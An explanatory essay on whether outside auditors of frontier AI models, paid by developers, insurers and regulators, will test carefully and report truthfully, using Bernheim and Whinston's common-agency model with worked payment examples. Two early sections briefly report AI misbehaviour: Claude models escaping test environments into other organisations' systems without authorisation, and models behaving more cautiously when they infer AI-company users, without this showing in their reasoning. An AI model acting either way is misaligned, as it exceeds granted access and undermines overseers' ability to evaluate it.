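# Common agency and the outside evaluator: would an auditor of a frontier AI model paid by several parties report truthfully?

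## One evaluator and several paying parties: the setting and the basic concepts

Outside evaluators test frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and report their findings to others. The developer usually pays, but a regulator may control the evaluator's licence, an insurer may use the findings to price the developer's risk, and customers may rely on them when choosing a supplier. Economists call this common agency, meaning that several parties independently offer incentives to the same agent. Bernheim and Whinston set out a general theory of it in *Common Agency* (1986), with brokers, taxpayers and middle managers in mind. For AI, the theory bears on whether an evaluator who answers to several parties at once will work carefully and report truthfully.

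### The White House accord and its auditors

Six companies had to start choosing such evaluators in late 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement that uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Companies should run internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls are running. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they are effective, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the reported problems.

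The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. None of these dates is a deadline for the auditor to finish any work. The accord adds no regulatory requirement, though its text leaves room for later legislation. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote Trump as calling the accord "morally binding".

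Even the auditor's task is loosely worded. In September, the auditor was to assess whether the controls work. Under the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", which could describe the team's job, the auditor's or both. Assessing controls differs from monitoring safety, because an auditor could find that every control works on a model that is dangerous in a way no control addresses.

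Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a larger gap. The accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would presumably gain from stricter entry rules, but the December deadlines do not fill the gap.

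### What each party wants from the report

Suppose one of the six hires an auditor in December, and an insurer and a regulator later rely on the same auditor's work. All three will read the same report but want somewhat different things from it.

The developer has an interest in accuracy. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Any developer would rather learn of such a weakness from its auditor than from a victim. But the developer also wants to release on schedule, reassure its customers and protect its trade secrets. It is therefore most willing to hear bad news early and in private, and least willing when a finding would delay a launch or reach the public.

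A regulator wants to stop dangerous models and let the others through, but it probably does not weigh the two possible mistakes equally. Officials who approve a model that goes on to do serious harm will have far more to answer for than officials who delay a harmless model for a month and draw complaints from one company. A regulator may therefore be content with an evaluator that tends to err on the side of reporting danger.

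The insurer comes closest to wanting an accurate report, because it uses the report to set a premium. If the estimated risk is too low, the insurer loses money on claims, and if it is too high, the developer buys cover elsewhere. But this interest extends only to losses the policy covers, because the insurer pays nothing for excluded harms or for the part of a catastrophe that exceeds the policy limit.

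Customers and the board committee also depend on the report, though they may not pay for it. Desai argues that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who did the assessment, which safeguards the assessor examined and what the assessment did not cover.

The parties' interests coincide on the most important matter, since none of them gains from a flaw that stays hidden until it causes a disaster. Their interests differ over borderline findings, scope, publication, and the bill, which each party would rather leave to the others. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that finds a serious cybersecurity vulnerability in a frontier model, and a developer that then disputes the finding or pushes to narrow the scope. The insurer and the regulator would want the original finding in full. Whether they get it depends partly on what the evaluator stands to gain or lose from each party.

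### The vocabulary of incentive contracts

A principal is a party that offers the evaluator a contract and cares about the result, such as an insurer that pays a bonus for each serious flaw the evaluator documents. The agent is the party that acts on those offers, here the evaluator, which decides how hard to test and what to write. In this literature, a contract is any rule that ties the agent's money to an outcome, so a regulator's fine for a missed flaw counts as much as a developer's fee.

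The evaluator responds to the aggregate contract, which is the sum of all the principals' payments for each outcome. Say a developer pays $500,000 whatever the evaluator finds, and an insurer adds $50,000 for each serious flaw. The evaluator then faces $500,000 for a clean result, $550,000 for one flaw and $600,000 for two. If a regulator fines the evaluator $200,000 whenever a missed flaw later comes to light, the total falls by that amount in those cases. Bernheim and Whinston assume that who pays which part makes no difference to the evaluator's choice. This assumption is reasonable for money, but less obviously so for loyalty or for friendships with a client's staff.

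Moral hazard arises when nobody can observe the agent's effort, and so nobody can pay for it directly. A report of "no serious flaws found" reads the same after three days of testing as after three months. The problem is acute in AI evaluation. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves, so readers have no checklist for judging the work. They can't judge it by the amount of material the auditor received either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, because auditors primarily need access to people.

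Test results are also a noisy sign of the evaluator's effort. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found in August 2026 that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who they infer the user is. Their answers tended to be more cautious when they inferred that the user worked at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user, which makes the change harder to spot. A diligent evaluator can therefore miss a flaw that an ordinary user later finds, and a principal who sees only the miss cannot tell whether the evaluator was unlucky or did too little work.

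If the principals can't observe the evaluator's effort, they have to tie its pay to something they can observe, so its pay depends partly on chance. A risk-averse evaluator prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. For example, a small evaluation firm with salaries to meet would take a sure $500,000 over an even chance of $1 million or nothing. To get such a firm to accept risky pay, the principals must offer more on average. In the 1986 model, the principals are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages. This assumption fits a large insurer fairly well but fits a regulator facing a possible catastrophe rather badly.

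Limited liability is a cap on how much the principals can make the agent pay. An evaluator with $2 million cannot compensate anyone for a $500 million accident, whatever its contract says. In the simplest version, the evaluator's total pay cannot fall below zero. Principals who cannot punish failure heavily have to reward success instead, which tends to leave the agent with a rent, meaning whatever it earns beyond the cost of its effort. An evaluator whose testing costs $300,000 and whose contracts bring in $450,000 on average has a rent of $150,000.

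Two benchmarks help measure the resulting loss. The first best is the best result available if effort were observable. A developer that could watch the testers would order six weeks of testing and pay for six weeks. The second best is the best result a single contract can achieve when effort is hidden. For example, the developer might base pay on whether an independent team, repeating some of the tests, finds something the evaluator missed.

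Several principals could in theory do as well as one by writing a joint contract. The ordinary theory of one principal and one agent covers this cooperative outcome. Bernheim and Whinston give the example of shareholders, who may disagree about a firm's aims but still set the managers' pay by a collective decision. Often no such procedure exists. Bernheim and Whinston observe that government agencies are notoriously bad at coordinating with one another, and the law can forbid firms in the same industry to cooperate over an agent they share. Principals who write their contracts separately may therefore suffer a further loss, beyond the one from hidden effort. The theory of common agency is largely a study of when that further loss arises.

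### Delegated and intrinsic common agency

In delegated common agency, several parties choose to let the same agent make certain decisions for them. Bernheim and Whinston's standard example is a broker who sells for several manufacturers. In the 1972 census, brokers and other merchandise agents handled over $85 billion of the $695 billion of American wholesale trade. Many manufacturers' agents refused to represent directly competing products, but their clients still competed for shares of the agent's selling effort. Two AI developers that hire the same small evaluation firm in the same month would similarly compete for the time of its best testers.

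Common agency is intrinsic when the agent must accept the terms of all its principals or leave altogether. A company, for example, pays tax to both state and federal governments, which may want different things from the tax system. In some firms, a brand manager reports to both a marketing chief and a finance chief, each with some control over the manager's pay.

An auditor that is chosen by the developer but also needs a government licence combines delegated and intrinsic common agency. Its relationship with the developer is delegated, because the developer selected it and it could have turned down the job and worked for someone else. Its relationship with the regulator is intrinsic, because no auditor can refuse the licence conditions and keep working as an auditor. An insurer that chooses to rely on the developer's auditor instead of sending its own adds another delegated relationship.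 The accord creates no licence, so under the accord alone all of these relationships are delegated. Proposals for government-licensed auditors would add an intrinsic one.

Bernheim and Whinston consider their model easy to apply to intrinsic cases, in which the agent must accept or reject all the offers together. They do not explicitly model the process of delegation, which they acknowledge complicates the analysis. For an AI auditor, that process includes the developer's choice of whom to hire, which gives the developer much of its influence.

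### Two meanings of "competing auditors"

The phrase "competing auditors" conflates two different situations. In the first, a single evaluator serves principals who compete for influence over its work. The developer would like a quick, narrow and favourable report, while the regulator would like a slow, broad and cautious one. In the second, several evaluators compete for clients, and a developer can compare their prices and perhaps their leniency.

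The common-agency model has one evaluator and several rival principals, who cannot take the work elsewhere. Competition for clients still affects whether an evaluator reports truthfully, because it adds a payment that appears in no contract, the fee for next year's audit. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an industry insider's commentary, warns that careless auditors can undercut those who do the work properly. The accord gives some reason to take this seriously, since six large buyers of audits are due to hire by the same date and there is no agreed definition of a qualified auditor. But competition need not favour lenient evaluators, because one with many possible clients can better afford to lose one, and insurers may place more trust in reports from a firm known for rigour.

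### Doing the work and stating the result

"Reporting truthfully" here requires the evaluator to do work that yields information and to state what it found. In the strict sense, a truthful report only states what the evaluator believes after its tests, and even a lazy evaluator can easily meet that standard.

Suppose an evaluator thinks, before testing, that a model has a 20 per cent chance of containing a dangerous flaw. Thorough tests would raise the figure to 65 per cent one time in four and lower it to 5 per cent three times in four. (The average is still 20 per cent, as it must be if the first estimate was reasonable.) An evaluator that skips the tests and reports 20 per cent is honest, but its readers learn no more than it knew at the start. One that skips the tests and reports 5 per cent claims a confidence that only testing could justify. One that runs the tests, arrives at 65 per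 cent and reports 5 per cent has done the work but lied about the result.

Cost, time and poor access reduce an evaluator's effort, while honesty suffers more from closeness to the client and the client's control over the text. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish. This would help them do the work, but Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that it was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", since auditors who share an office with the staff may grow reluctant to criticise them. Under the same proposal Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thought that reserving any right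 to redact showed that the company would keep control over the text. Edwards expected decisions about redactions to be political and commercial rather than technical.

A narrow scope can damage either requirement. If a developer and its evaluator agree to leave a major risk out of the tests, the evaluation produces no information about that risk, and a candid report cannot supply it. The report is still truthful if it states the omission clearly. But if it lets customers mistake a limited check for a general endorsement, a danger Desai raises, it misleads them even if every sentence in it is accurate.

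As it stands, Bernheim and Whinston's model covers only one of these requirements. Their agent takes a hidden action, all the principals can see the outcome, and payment depends on that outcome. The agent never reports anything. An evaluator makes two hidden choices, how hard to test and whether to report what it believes. Its report cannot serve as the outcome, because the evaluator can write whatever the contracts reward. Payment for accuracy must depend on a separate fact, such as a later accident or the result of a repeated test. For rare disasters, that fact may take years to emerge, and in most cases it never will.

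## The Bernheim and Whinston model, step by step

Suppose an independent team repeats some of an evaluator's tests and either confirms the result or finds a flaw the evaluator missed. A developer and an insurer can both see the outcome, so each can base its payments to the evaluator on it, as the principals do in Bernheim and Whinston's model.

### The players and the order of moves

The model has one agent and J principals, where J is at least two. The principals simultaneously announce payment schedules, each listing a payment for every possible outcome. The agent either accepts all the schedules or rejects them all, in which case nobody pays. If it accepts, it takes an action that no principal can see and that affects the probability of each outcome. Everyone then observes the outcome, and the principals pay what they promised.

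Bernheim and Whinston describe an action only by its effect on those chances. With N possible outcomes, an action is a list p of N probabilities that add up to one. If thorough testing gives a 90 per cent chance that the repeat confirms the result, "test thoroughly" is the list (0.9, 0.1). The agent picks one list from those available to it.

Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena (2026), in *Contracts with Cooperating Principals*, call this the classical model of several principals with one agent. They say the principals compete because the agent takes a single action that applies to them all. For example, an evaluator can't run the same tests thoroughly for the insurer and quickly for the developer.

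The list qᵢ gives what each outcome is worth to principal i before it pays the agent, and yᵢ gives the payment it offers for each outcome. Without a subscript, q and y are the totals over all the principals, so y is the aggregate contract. If p lists the probabilities of the outcomes, p·q is the expected value of q, which is the sum of each outcome's total worth multiplied by its probability. Principal i expects p·(qᵢ − yᵢ) if the agent takes part, and gets a fixed amount rᵢ if the agent does not.

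A pair (p, y) is implementable if the agent would choose the action p when it faces the total y. In the standard version, the agent weighs its utility from money against its cost of effort, and takes part only if the result is at least as good as its best alternative. Several of the results hold under weaker assumptions. Bernheim and Whinston note that the "choice" could emerge from a complex interaction inside an organisation, so these results could apply to an evaluation firm whose testers and sales staff want different things.

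In an invented example, the developer can launch its model on schedule whatever the repeat test finds, so it cares only a little about the outcome, while the insurer cares a great deal.

| | Repeat confirms the result | Repeat finds a missed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the developer | $600,000 | $540,000 |
| Worth to the insurer | $900,000 | $0 |
| Joint worth | $1,500,000 | $540,000 |

Thorough testing costs the evaluator $300,000 and gives a 90 per cent chance of confirmation. A quick test costs $200,000 and gives a 50 per cent chance. The evaluator is risk-neutral and has no better use for its time. After covering the evaluator's costs, the principals jointly expect $1,104,000 from thorough testing and $820,000 from the quick test, so if they acted together they would choose thorough testing. They could get it by paying a total of $330,000 if the repeat confirms the result and $30,000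 if it doesn't. The evaluator would then receive an average of $300,000 for thorough testing, which equals its cost, and $180,000 for a quick test, which is $20,000 less than its cost.

### Undoing the other offers

Suppose the developer and the insurer write separate contracts and each offers half of that total: $165,000 for a confirmed result and $15,000 otherwise. The evaluator tests thoroughly, and the developer expects to keep $444,000.

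The developer can do better by bringing the evaluator's total pay to a flat $200,000, which is enough to buy the quick test. The insurer already offers $165,000 for a confirmed result and $15,000 for a missed flaw, so the developer offers the remaining $35,000 and $185,000, respectively. This cancels the insurer's incentive, and the evaluator, who now receives $200,000 either way, runs the quick test. The developer's expected gain rises to $460,000, while the insurer's falls from $660,000 to $360,000.

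Any principal can do this. When principal i chooses its own offer, taking the others' offers as given, it is in effect choosing the total y, because it can always offer the difference between y and what the others have promised. Its expected payoff is then

p·(qᵢ + the others' offers − y).

Every principal thus chooses from the same set of implementable pairs of action and total, and will switch if it prefers another pair. In equilibrium they must therefore all favour the same pair, however much their interests differ to begin with. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Equilibria in Two-type Common Agency Screening Games*, credit this argument to Bernheim and Whinston. They apply it to agents with private information about their own costs, and note that it works for any game in which each principal's payoff depends only on its own contract and the total.

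An equilibrium must also leave every principal at least as well off as it would be without the agent, because Bernheim and Whinston assume that any principal can drive the agent away, if necessary by demanding a large enough payment from it.

### Lemma 1 and the equilibrium offers

Call the equilibrium action p₀ and the equilibrium total y₀. Since this pair maximises every principal's payoff, it also maximises the sum of their payoffs. In that sum, the principals' own values add up to q. Each principal's offer appears in the calculations of the J − 1 others, which gives (J − 1)y₀. Each principal also subtracts the whole of the new total, which gives Jy. The pair (p₀, y₀) must therefore maximise

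p·(q + (J − 1)y₀ − Jy)

over all implementable pairs (p, y). Adding up the participation conditions gives a further requirement, p₀·(q − y₀) ≥ r, where r is what the principals would have in total without the agent.

Lemma 1 is that these two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. Bernheim and Whinston prove sufficiency by writing down offers that work for any pair meeting them:

yᵢ = [(J − 1)qᵢ − q₋ᵢ + y₀]/J + aᵢ

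Here q₋ᵢ is what the outcomes are worth to all the principals other than i, and the aᵢ are fixed fees that add up to zero. If the others make these offers, principal i's payoff from any pair (p, y) is p·([q + (J − 1)y₀]/J − y) plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this is the lemma's expression divided by J, which is the same for every principal. A pair that maximises the lemma's expression is therefore each principal's best choice. Setting each fee aᵢ to r/J − rᵢ makes everyone want to take part.

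In the example, without any fixed fees, the formula gives these offers:

| | Repeat confirms the result | Repeat finds a missed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $15,000 | $285,000 |
| Insurer pays | $315,000 | −$255,000 |
| Evaluator receives | $330,000 | $30,000 |
| Developer keeps | $585,000 | $255,000 |
| Insurer keeps | $585,000 | $255,000 |

Bernheim and Whinston interpret such offers as side payments that the principals make to each other through the agent. With J principals, each gives every other principal 1/J of its own payoff, or half when there are two, and they split the agent's pay equally. After a confirmed result, the insurer owes the developer $450,000 and the developer owes the insurer $300,000, so the insurer owes a net $150,000. Each also owes the evaluator $165,000. The insurer therefore pays the evaluator $315,000, and the developer pays $15,000. After a missed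 flaw, the developer owes the insurer $270,000, the insurer owes the developer nothing, and each owes the evaluator $15,000. The developer therefore pays the evaluator $285,000, and the insurer collects $255,000 from the evaluator.

The side payments give both principals the same stake in careful work. A missed flaw used to cost the developer $60,000 and the insurer $900,000. After the payments, it costs each of them $330,000, and the developer no longer gains by switching to the quick test.

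If the evaluator responds only to its total pay, as the model requires, nobody can judge its incentives from one contract. The developer's contract looks corrupt on its own because it pays the evaluator nineteen times as much for a flawed evaluation as for a sound one, but the evaluator earns $300,000 more in total when the repeat confirms its result.

### Who ends up with the gains

The fixed fees aᵢ can divide the gains among the principals in almost any way. They only have to add up to zero and leave each principal with at least rᵢ. If the developer pays $100,000 more after either outcome and the insurer pays $100,000 less, the evaluator receives the same total and works just as hard. If rᵢ is zero for both principals, either one could end up with anything from none to all of the expected $1,104,000.

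The theory therefore does not predict who pays an evaluator's fixed fee. If the evaluator must accept all the offers or none, it also does not matter who pays it. A developer that pays the entire fee has no more influence over the work than one that pays none of it, because influence comes from payments that change with the outcome.

### When separate contracts do as well as a joint one

The principals get whatever action they end up with at the lowest possible total cost (Theorem 1). This follows from Lemma 1, because if the action stays fixed at p₀, only the payment in the lemma's expression can change, so y₀ must be the cheapest total payment that induces p₀. Economically, this holds because a principal who found a cheaper way to get the same work could offset the other offers, put the cheaper total in place and keep the entire saving. In this model, rivalry between an insurer and a developer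 therefore does not raise the evaluator's average pay for a given amount of work, and any loss must come from a poor choice of action.

To see when the principals choose well, rewrite the expression in Lemma 1 as

p·(q − y) + (J − 1) × p·(y₀ − y).

The part before the plus sign is the principals' joint profit, which is all they would care about if they cooperated. The rest compares what the existing total y₀ and the new total y would pay for an action. If the cooperative action and contract maximise both parts, they also form an equilibrium. Theorem 2 covers three cases in which they do.

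One case is a flat cooperative contract. Here the agent's favourite action is also the one the principals jointly prefer, so they need only pay the agent enough to take part. An evaluator that prefers thorough work to quick work, and whose clients jointly want thorough work, fits this case. So does pure conflict, in which outcomes shift money between principals without changing their joint total. If the agent is risk-averse, the cooperative outcome is then a flat fee for whichever action is cheapest to obtain, and separate contracts reach it too. That is efficient for the principals but does little for anyone else who relies on the evaluator's work.

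In another case, the same contract is the cheapest way to induce each action. This happens when a risk-averse agent doesn't mind which action it takes, like an evaluator choosing between two equally laborious sets of tests. The result is strongest here, because no equilibrium of any kind leads to a different outcome.

The remaining case is a risk-neutral agent, as in the example. Bentz (1999), in *Essays in the Theory of Organizational Structure*, gives the usual intuition that a single principal would sell the whole business to such an agent for a flat fee, and the agent would then bear every consequence of its choices. The rewritten expression gives the same answer. The existing total of $330,000 or $30,000 would pay an average of $180,000 for a quick test, but inducing a quick test costs $200,000. A principal who switched to it would lose on both joint profit and the payment comparison.

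### Strong equilibrium

An ordinary equilibrium only requires that no principal can gain by changing only its own offer, so some bad outcomes are possible even with a risk-neutral agent. In the example, suppose that under the two principals' combined offers, the evaluator pays $100,000 for a confirmed result and receives $500,000 for a missed flaw. The evaluator runs the quick test, which earns it $200,000 on average and covers its cost. If the offers follow the formula in Lemma 1, each principal expects $410,000. Either could restore thorough testing by offsetting the other's offer, but it would then expect only $382,000, so neither does.

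Acting together, however, they could raise their joint gain from $820,000 to $1,104,000. Robert Aumann's concept of a strong equilibrium rules out such cases by requiring that no group of principals can gain by changing its offers together. In all three cases of Theorem 2, the cooperative outcome arises in a strong equilibrium, and no strong equilibrium produces a different outcome, because all the principals together could gain by changing their offers. Smaller groups cannot gain this way in a strong equilibrium either. For example, an insurer and a developer could not gain by agreeing on new offers without the regulator's knowledge.

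This is reassuring only if the principals can talk to each other. To get away from the quick test, two principals must change both contracts at once, and they often have no way to do that.

### When separate contracts do worse

In all three favourable cases, the principals would lose nothing from hidden action if they cooperated, because a joint contract would achieve the first best at first-best cost. Under Theorem 3, which concerns the other situations, no equilibrium reaches the cooperative outcome if the agent is risk-averse, the best joint contract pays different amounts for different outcomes, and the agent's action responds smoothly to small changes in pay.

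If the agent is risk-averse, a small change that evens out its pay across outcomes saves money but weakens its incentive to work. At the best joint contract, these effects exactly balance, so a change that saves $900 in pay also costs the principals $900 through slightly worse testing. If there are three principals and side payments have given them equal stakes, one who makes the change alone keeps the whole $900 saving but bears only $300 of the loss. That principal gains $600 by making the change, so the cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium. Another theorem gives conditions under which the agent's equilibrium effort is too low.

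In their summary, Bernheim and Whinston combine Theorems 2 and 3, stating that separate contracts lead to an efficient action if and only if cooperating principals would have achieved the first best at first-best cost. Mastrolia and Ren (2018), in *Principal-Agent Problem with Common Agency without Communication*, found the same pattern in a model where work and results unfold continuously. With two principals and a risk-averse agent, separate and joint contracting led to the same effort only in the first-best case.

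The requirement that the response be smooth matters because an agent with only a few possible actions may not react at all to a small change in pay. For example, suppose an evaluator's satisfaction from money is the square root of its pay in thousands of dollars. It needs a satisfaction of 10 to agree to the quick test and 14 to agree to the thorough one, and the chances of confirmation are as before. A flat $100,000 is enough for the quick test. The cheapest contract for thorough testing pays $225,000 for a confirmed result and $25,000 otherwise, an average of $205,000. If the evaluator ran the quick test under this contract, the principals would pay it $125,000 on average, which is $25,000 more than the flat fee.

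By Lemma 1, thorough testing is then an equilibrium only if it adds at least $25,000 × (J − 1) to the principals' joint profit. That minimum is $25,000 with two principals and $100,000 with five. If the principals cooperated, they would want thorough testing whenever it raised their joint profit. If it adds $60,000, two principals can sustain it with separate contracts, but five cannot. In this example, each additional principal makes thorough testing harder to sustain, even though the work and its total value stay the same.

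### Does an equilibrium always exist?

An equilibrium always exists, but it may be one in which the agent does not take part. This happens when every principal demands a large payment from the agent, because no single principal can then profitably persuade it to take part. Bernheim and Whinston set these cases aside and ask when there is an equilibrium in which the agent works. Theorem 2 answers this question for the three cases it covers.

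By Theorem 5, an equilibrium exists if the agent is risk-averse and has only two possible actions. The five principals above therefore still have an equilibrium, in which they get the quick test. The equilibrium is not always unique. With two principals and a gain of $60,000, either test can be the equilibrium outcome under Lemma 1.

Theorem 6 allows many actions, but only under stricter conditions. The available actions must form a closed and bounded set in which any mixture of two actions is also available. The cheapest contract must change continuously with the action, and its cost must be convex, so that a mixture of two actions never costs more than the average of their costs. Bernheim and Whinston knew of no general condition that guarantees convexity. They had neither a general proof that an equilibrium exists nor a counterexample.

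Later work has filled part of the gap. Frayssé (1993), in a paper also titled *Common Agency*, dealt with the case of two possible outcomes, which includes the repeated test in these examples. But *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) still describes equilibria as hard to characterise, because a principal's best responses need not form a convex set.

### Assumptions that an evaluation contract might break

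**All or nothing.** In the model, the agent must accept every offer or none. Bentz points out that delegated common agency, in which the agent can accept some offers and refuse others, further limits what the principals can do. In the example, suppose the developer takes over $100,000 of the insurer's share of the bill. The developer then pays $115,000 for a confirmed result and $385,000 for a missed flaw, while the insurer pays $215,000 in the first case and collects $355,000 in the second. The totals are unchanged, so an evaluator that must take both offers still tests thoroughly. But the split matters a great deal if the evaluator is free to choose, because it would then reject the insurer's contract, run the quick test for the developer alone and make an average profit of $50,000. Evaluators hired under the White House accord are free to accept one offer and refuse another.

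**The model assumes that all principals see the same outcomes.** A principal can undo another's incentive only if it can tie its own payments to the same outcomes. In practice, a developer may learn of an incident that its insurer never hears about. *Information Sharing in Common Agency* (Maier and Ottaviani, 2008) studies two principals who each have their own noisy measure of an agent's effort. If they share their measures, each can judge the effort better, but each also relies more on the other to motivate the agent. Sharing always helps when the less informed principal cares more about the result, and it does harm when that principal cares somewhat less than the other. Giving every client access to all of an evaluator's files could therefore weaken the evaluator's incentives.

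*Information alliance in common agency* (Costa Lima, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion for cases where the agent works on a separate project for each principal and the principals cannot punish the agent heavily. In these cases, a principal benefits from revealing its own project's result, because the other principal can then tie payments to that result, and the first can pay the agent less. Two insurers that cover different developers but use the same evaluator would be closer to this case.

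**Payments in either direction.** The side payments often require the agent to pay one of the principals. In the example, the evaluator pays the insurer $255,000 after a missed flaw, which it can afford only because the developer has just paid it $285,000. *Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023) models interest groups that compete to influence a policy-maker. The outcome is efficient if the groups can both pay and charge a risk-neutral policy-maker, but inefficient if they can only pay, in which case some groups may drop out. Lefebvre and Martimort find it implausible that a politician would compensate a group for an unwelcome decision, and an evaluator might be just as reluctant to pay an insurer. Regulators, by contrast, can usually fine an evaluator more easily than they can pay it a bonus.

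Bernheim and Whinston consider only pure strategies, in which each principal announces one definite payment schedule. The model therefore excludes an insurer that draws lots between offering a generous bonus and a small one. It can still include random inspections. If the insurer repeats one evaluation in ten, chosen by lot, "no repeat took place" is just another outcome with its own payment.

The model has a single round. The principals make their offers, the agent acts, and they settle payment when the outcome is known, so the prospect of next year's fee doesn't affect the agent's choice. Settlement may be a problem if the outcome is a rare accident, because the evaluator may have closed before the accident happens.

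## When the principals' combined interests favour an accurate report

The agent in Bernheim and Whinston's model never reports anything, but the model can cover an evaluator if the evaluator's action and the outcome each have two parts. The action is a level of effort and a rule for what to write after each possible test result. The evaluator might test thoroughly and report what it finds, test thoroughly and clear the AI model whatever it finds, or skip the tests and clear the AI model.

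An outcome consists of the report and what later proves true. If the evaluator must either clear a model or flag it as dangerous, and the model later proves either safe or dangerous, there are four possible outcomes. The principals can't see what the evaluator believed, so they can't pay for honesty directly, but they can pay a different amount for each outcome. Assume for now that the truth eventually comes out about all models, including those nobody releases.

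If the evaluator is also risk-neutral and can pay any penalty it owes, separate contracts can achieve the cooperative outcome, and always do so in a strong equilibrium. Mastrolia and Ren likewise solve a continuous-time version of the problem for risk-neutral principals by merging them into one. The principals therefore get careful tests and a truthful report if those maximise their combined payoff after the evaluator's costs, but a false report if that maximises it instead.

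### The threshold for honest testing

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. Testing costs $1 million and reveals whether the model is dangerous. Clearance lets the developer release the model and is worth $10 million to it, while a flagged model stays unreleased and earns nothing. If the developer releases a dangerous model, the parties with contracts lose $L million in total.

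| What the evaluator does | Which models it clears | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports honestly | Safe ones | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 |
| Clears every model untested | All | 10 − 0.2L |
| Flags every model untested | None | 0 |

Honest testing beats blanket clearance if 7 is more than 10 − 0.2L, which means that L must exceed 15. More generally, if clearance is worth V, testing costs c and the chance of danger is d, the condition is

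L > V + c/d.

In the example, the evaluator has to test five models on average to find a dangerous one, which costs 5. Blocking that model then costs the developer 10. The loss that the parties avoid has to be at least the sum of these two costs.

If L is below 10, the parties would jointly prefer to release a model they knew was dangerous, so they would want a false report even if testing were free. If L is between 10 and 15, they would block a model they knew was dangerous, but testing costs too much to be worthwhile. Cheaper testing helps only in the second case. If a test cost 0.4, for example, the value of L above which testing is worthwhile would fall from 15 to 12.

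The threshold rises sharply when dangerous models are rare. If only one model in a hundred were dangerous, finding a dangerous one would cost 100 on average, and L would have to exceed 110.

Now suppose the developer is the only principal and would lose 5 if it released a dangerous model. Blanket clearance gives it 10 − 1 = 9 and honest testing gives it 7, so it prefers blanket clearance. Adding an insurer that would lose 23 from the same release raises L to 28. Blanket clearance then gives the two principals together only 4.4, while honest testing still gives them 7. A truthful report now serves the parties who pay for it, even though the evaluator and its tests have not changed.

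### Contracts that lead to the honest report

Under one total contract that works, the evaluator receives 1 for any report that proves right, pays 5 for clearing a dangerous model, and pays 1 for flagging a safe one. An evaluator that tests and reports honestly breaks even after the cost of testing. An evaluator that skips testing loses 0.2 on average if it clears every model and 0.6 if it flags every model.

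Bernheim and Whinston's formula divides this total between the two principals as follows. A minus sign means that the evaluator pays.

| Outcome | Developer pays | Insurer pays | Evaluator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared, safe | 5.5 | −4.5 | 1 |
| Cleared, dangerous | 11.5 | −16.5 | −5 |
| Flagged, safe | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Flagged, dangerous | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The developer and the insurer each expect 3.5, half of the combined 7. The developer could change its offer to pay the evaluator to clear every model, but it would have to compensate the evaluator for everything the insurer charges, including 16.5 whenever a cleared model proved dangerous. The developer would then expect only 2.1, so it has no reason to try.

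Without coordination, the same two principals can get stuck with blanket clearance, much as the principals in the earlier example could get stuck with the quick test. Suppose each charges the evaluator 5 for correctly flagging a dangerous model, and their other payments cancel out. The evaluator then clears everything untested. It never flags a model, so neither principal collects the charge or gains by dropping it. If the formula divides the gains as before, each expects 2.2, but an insurer that offset the developer's charge and paid for the tests would get only 2.

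Both cases assume that each principal can tie its payments to all four outcomes. *Contractual Externalities and Common Agency Equilibria* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) studies narrower contracts, in which two retailers buy from the same manufacturer and each can contract only on the quantity it buys itself. Many quantities are then possible in equilibrium. If making more for one retailer raises the cost of making more for the other, none of the equilibria described in the paper gives the retailers the quantities they would have chosen together. If it lowers that cost, the cooperative quantity is possible, but only at one end of the equilibrium range. An evaluation firm with a few skilled testers seems closer to the case where costs rise, since work for one client delays work for another. Its clients could therefore fall short of their joint interest even if that interest favours accuracy.

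### Partial conflict and full conflict

In the example, the developer on its own would have every model cleared, while the insurer, which gains nothing from a release, would be content to have every model flagged. Their interests conflict only partly, because accurate reports increase the total payoff they can divide between them.

The principals share other gains besides finding flaws early. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), rigorous audits can also win over hesitant business and government customers and give a developer evidence to use in court. Investors and customers have better reason to rely on the developer's safety claims, and customers don't each have to do their own assessment.

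Some of these gains depend on customers' beliefs about the evaluator, which may be wrong. If clearance is worth 10 because customers assume the evaluator always tests, it is still worth 10 when the evaluator skips the tests once. If customers found out and clearance was then worth only 6, blanket clearance would yield less than 7 even without accident losses. Customers' trust therefore encourages accurate reports only to the extent that customers can detect careless work.

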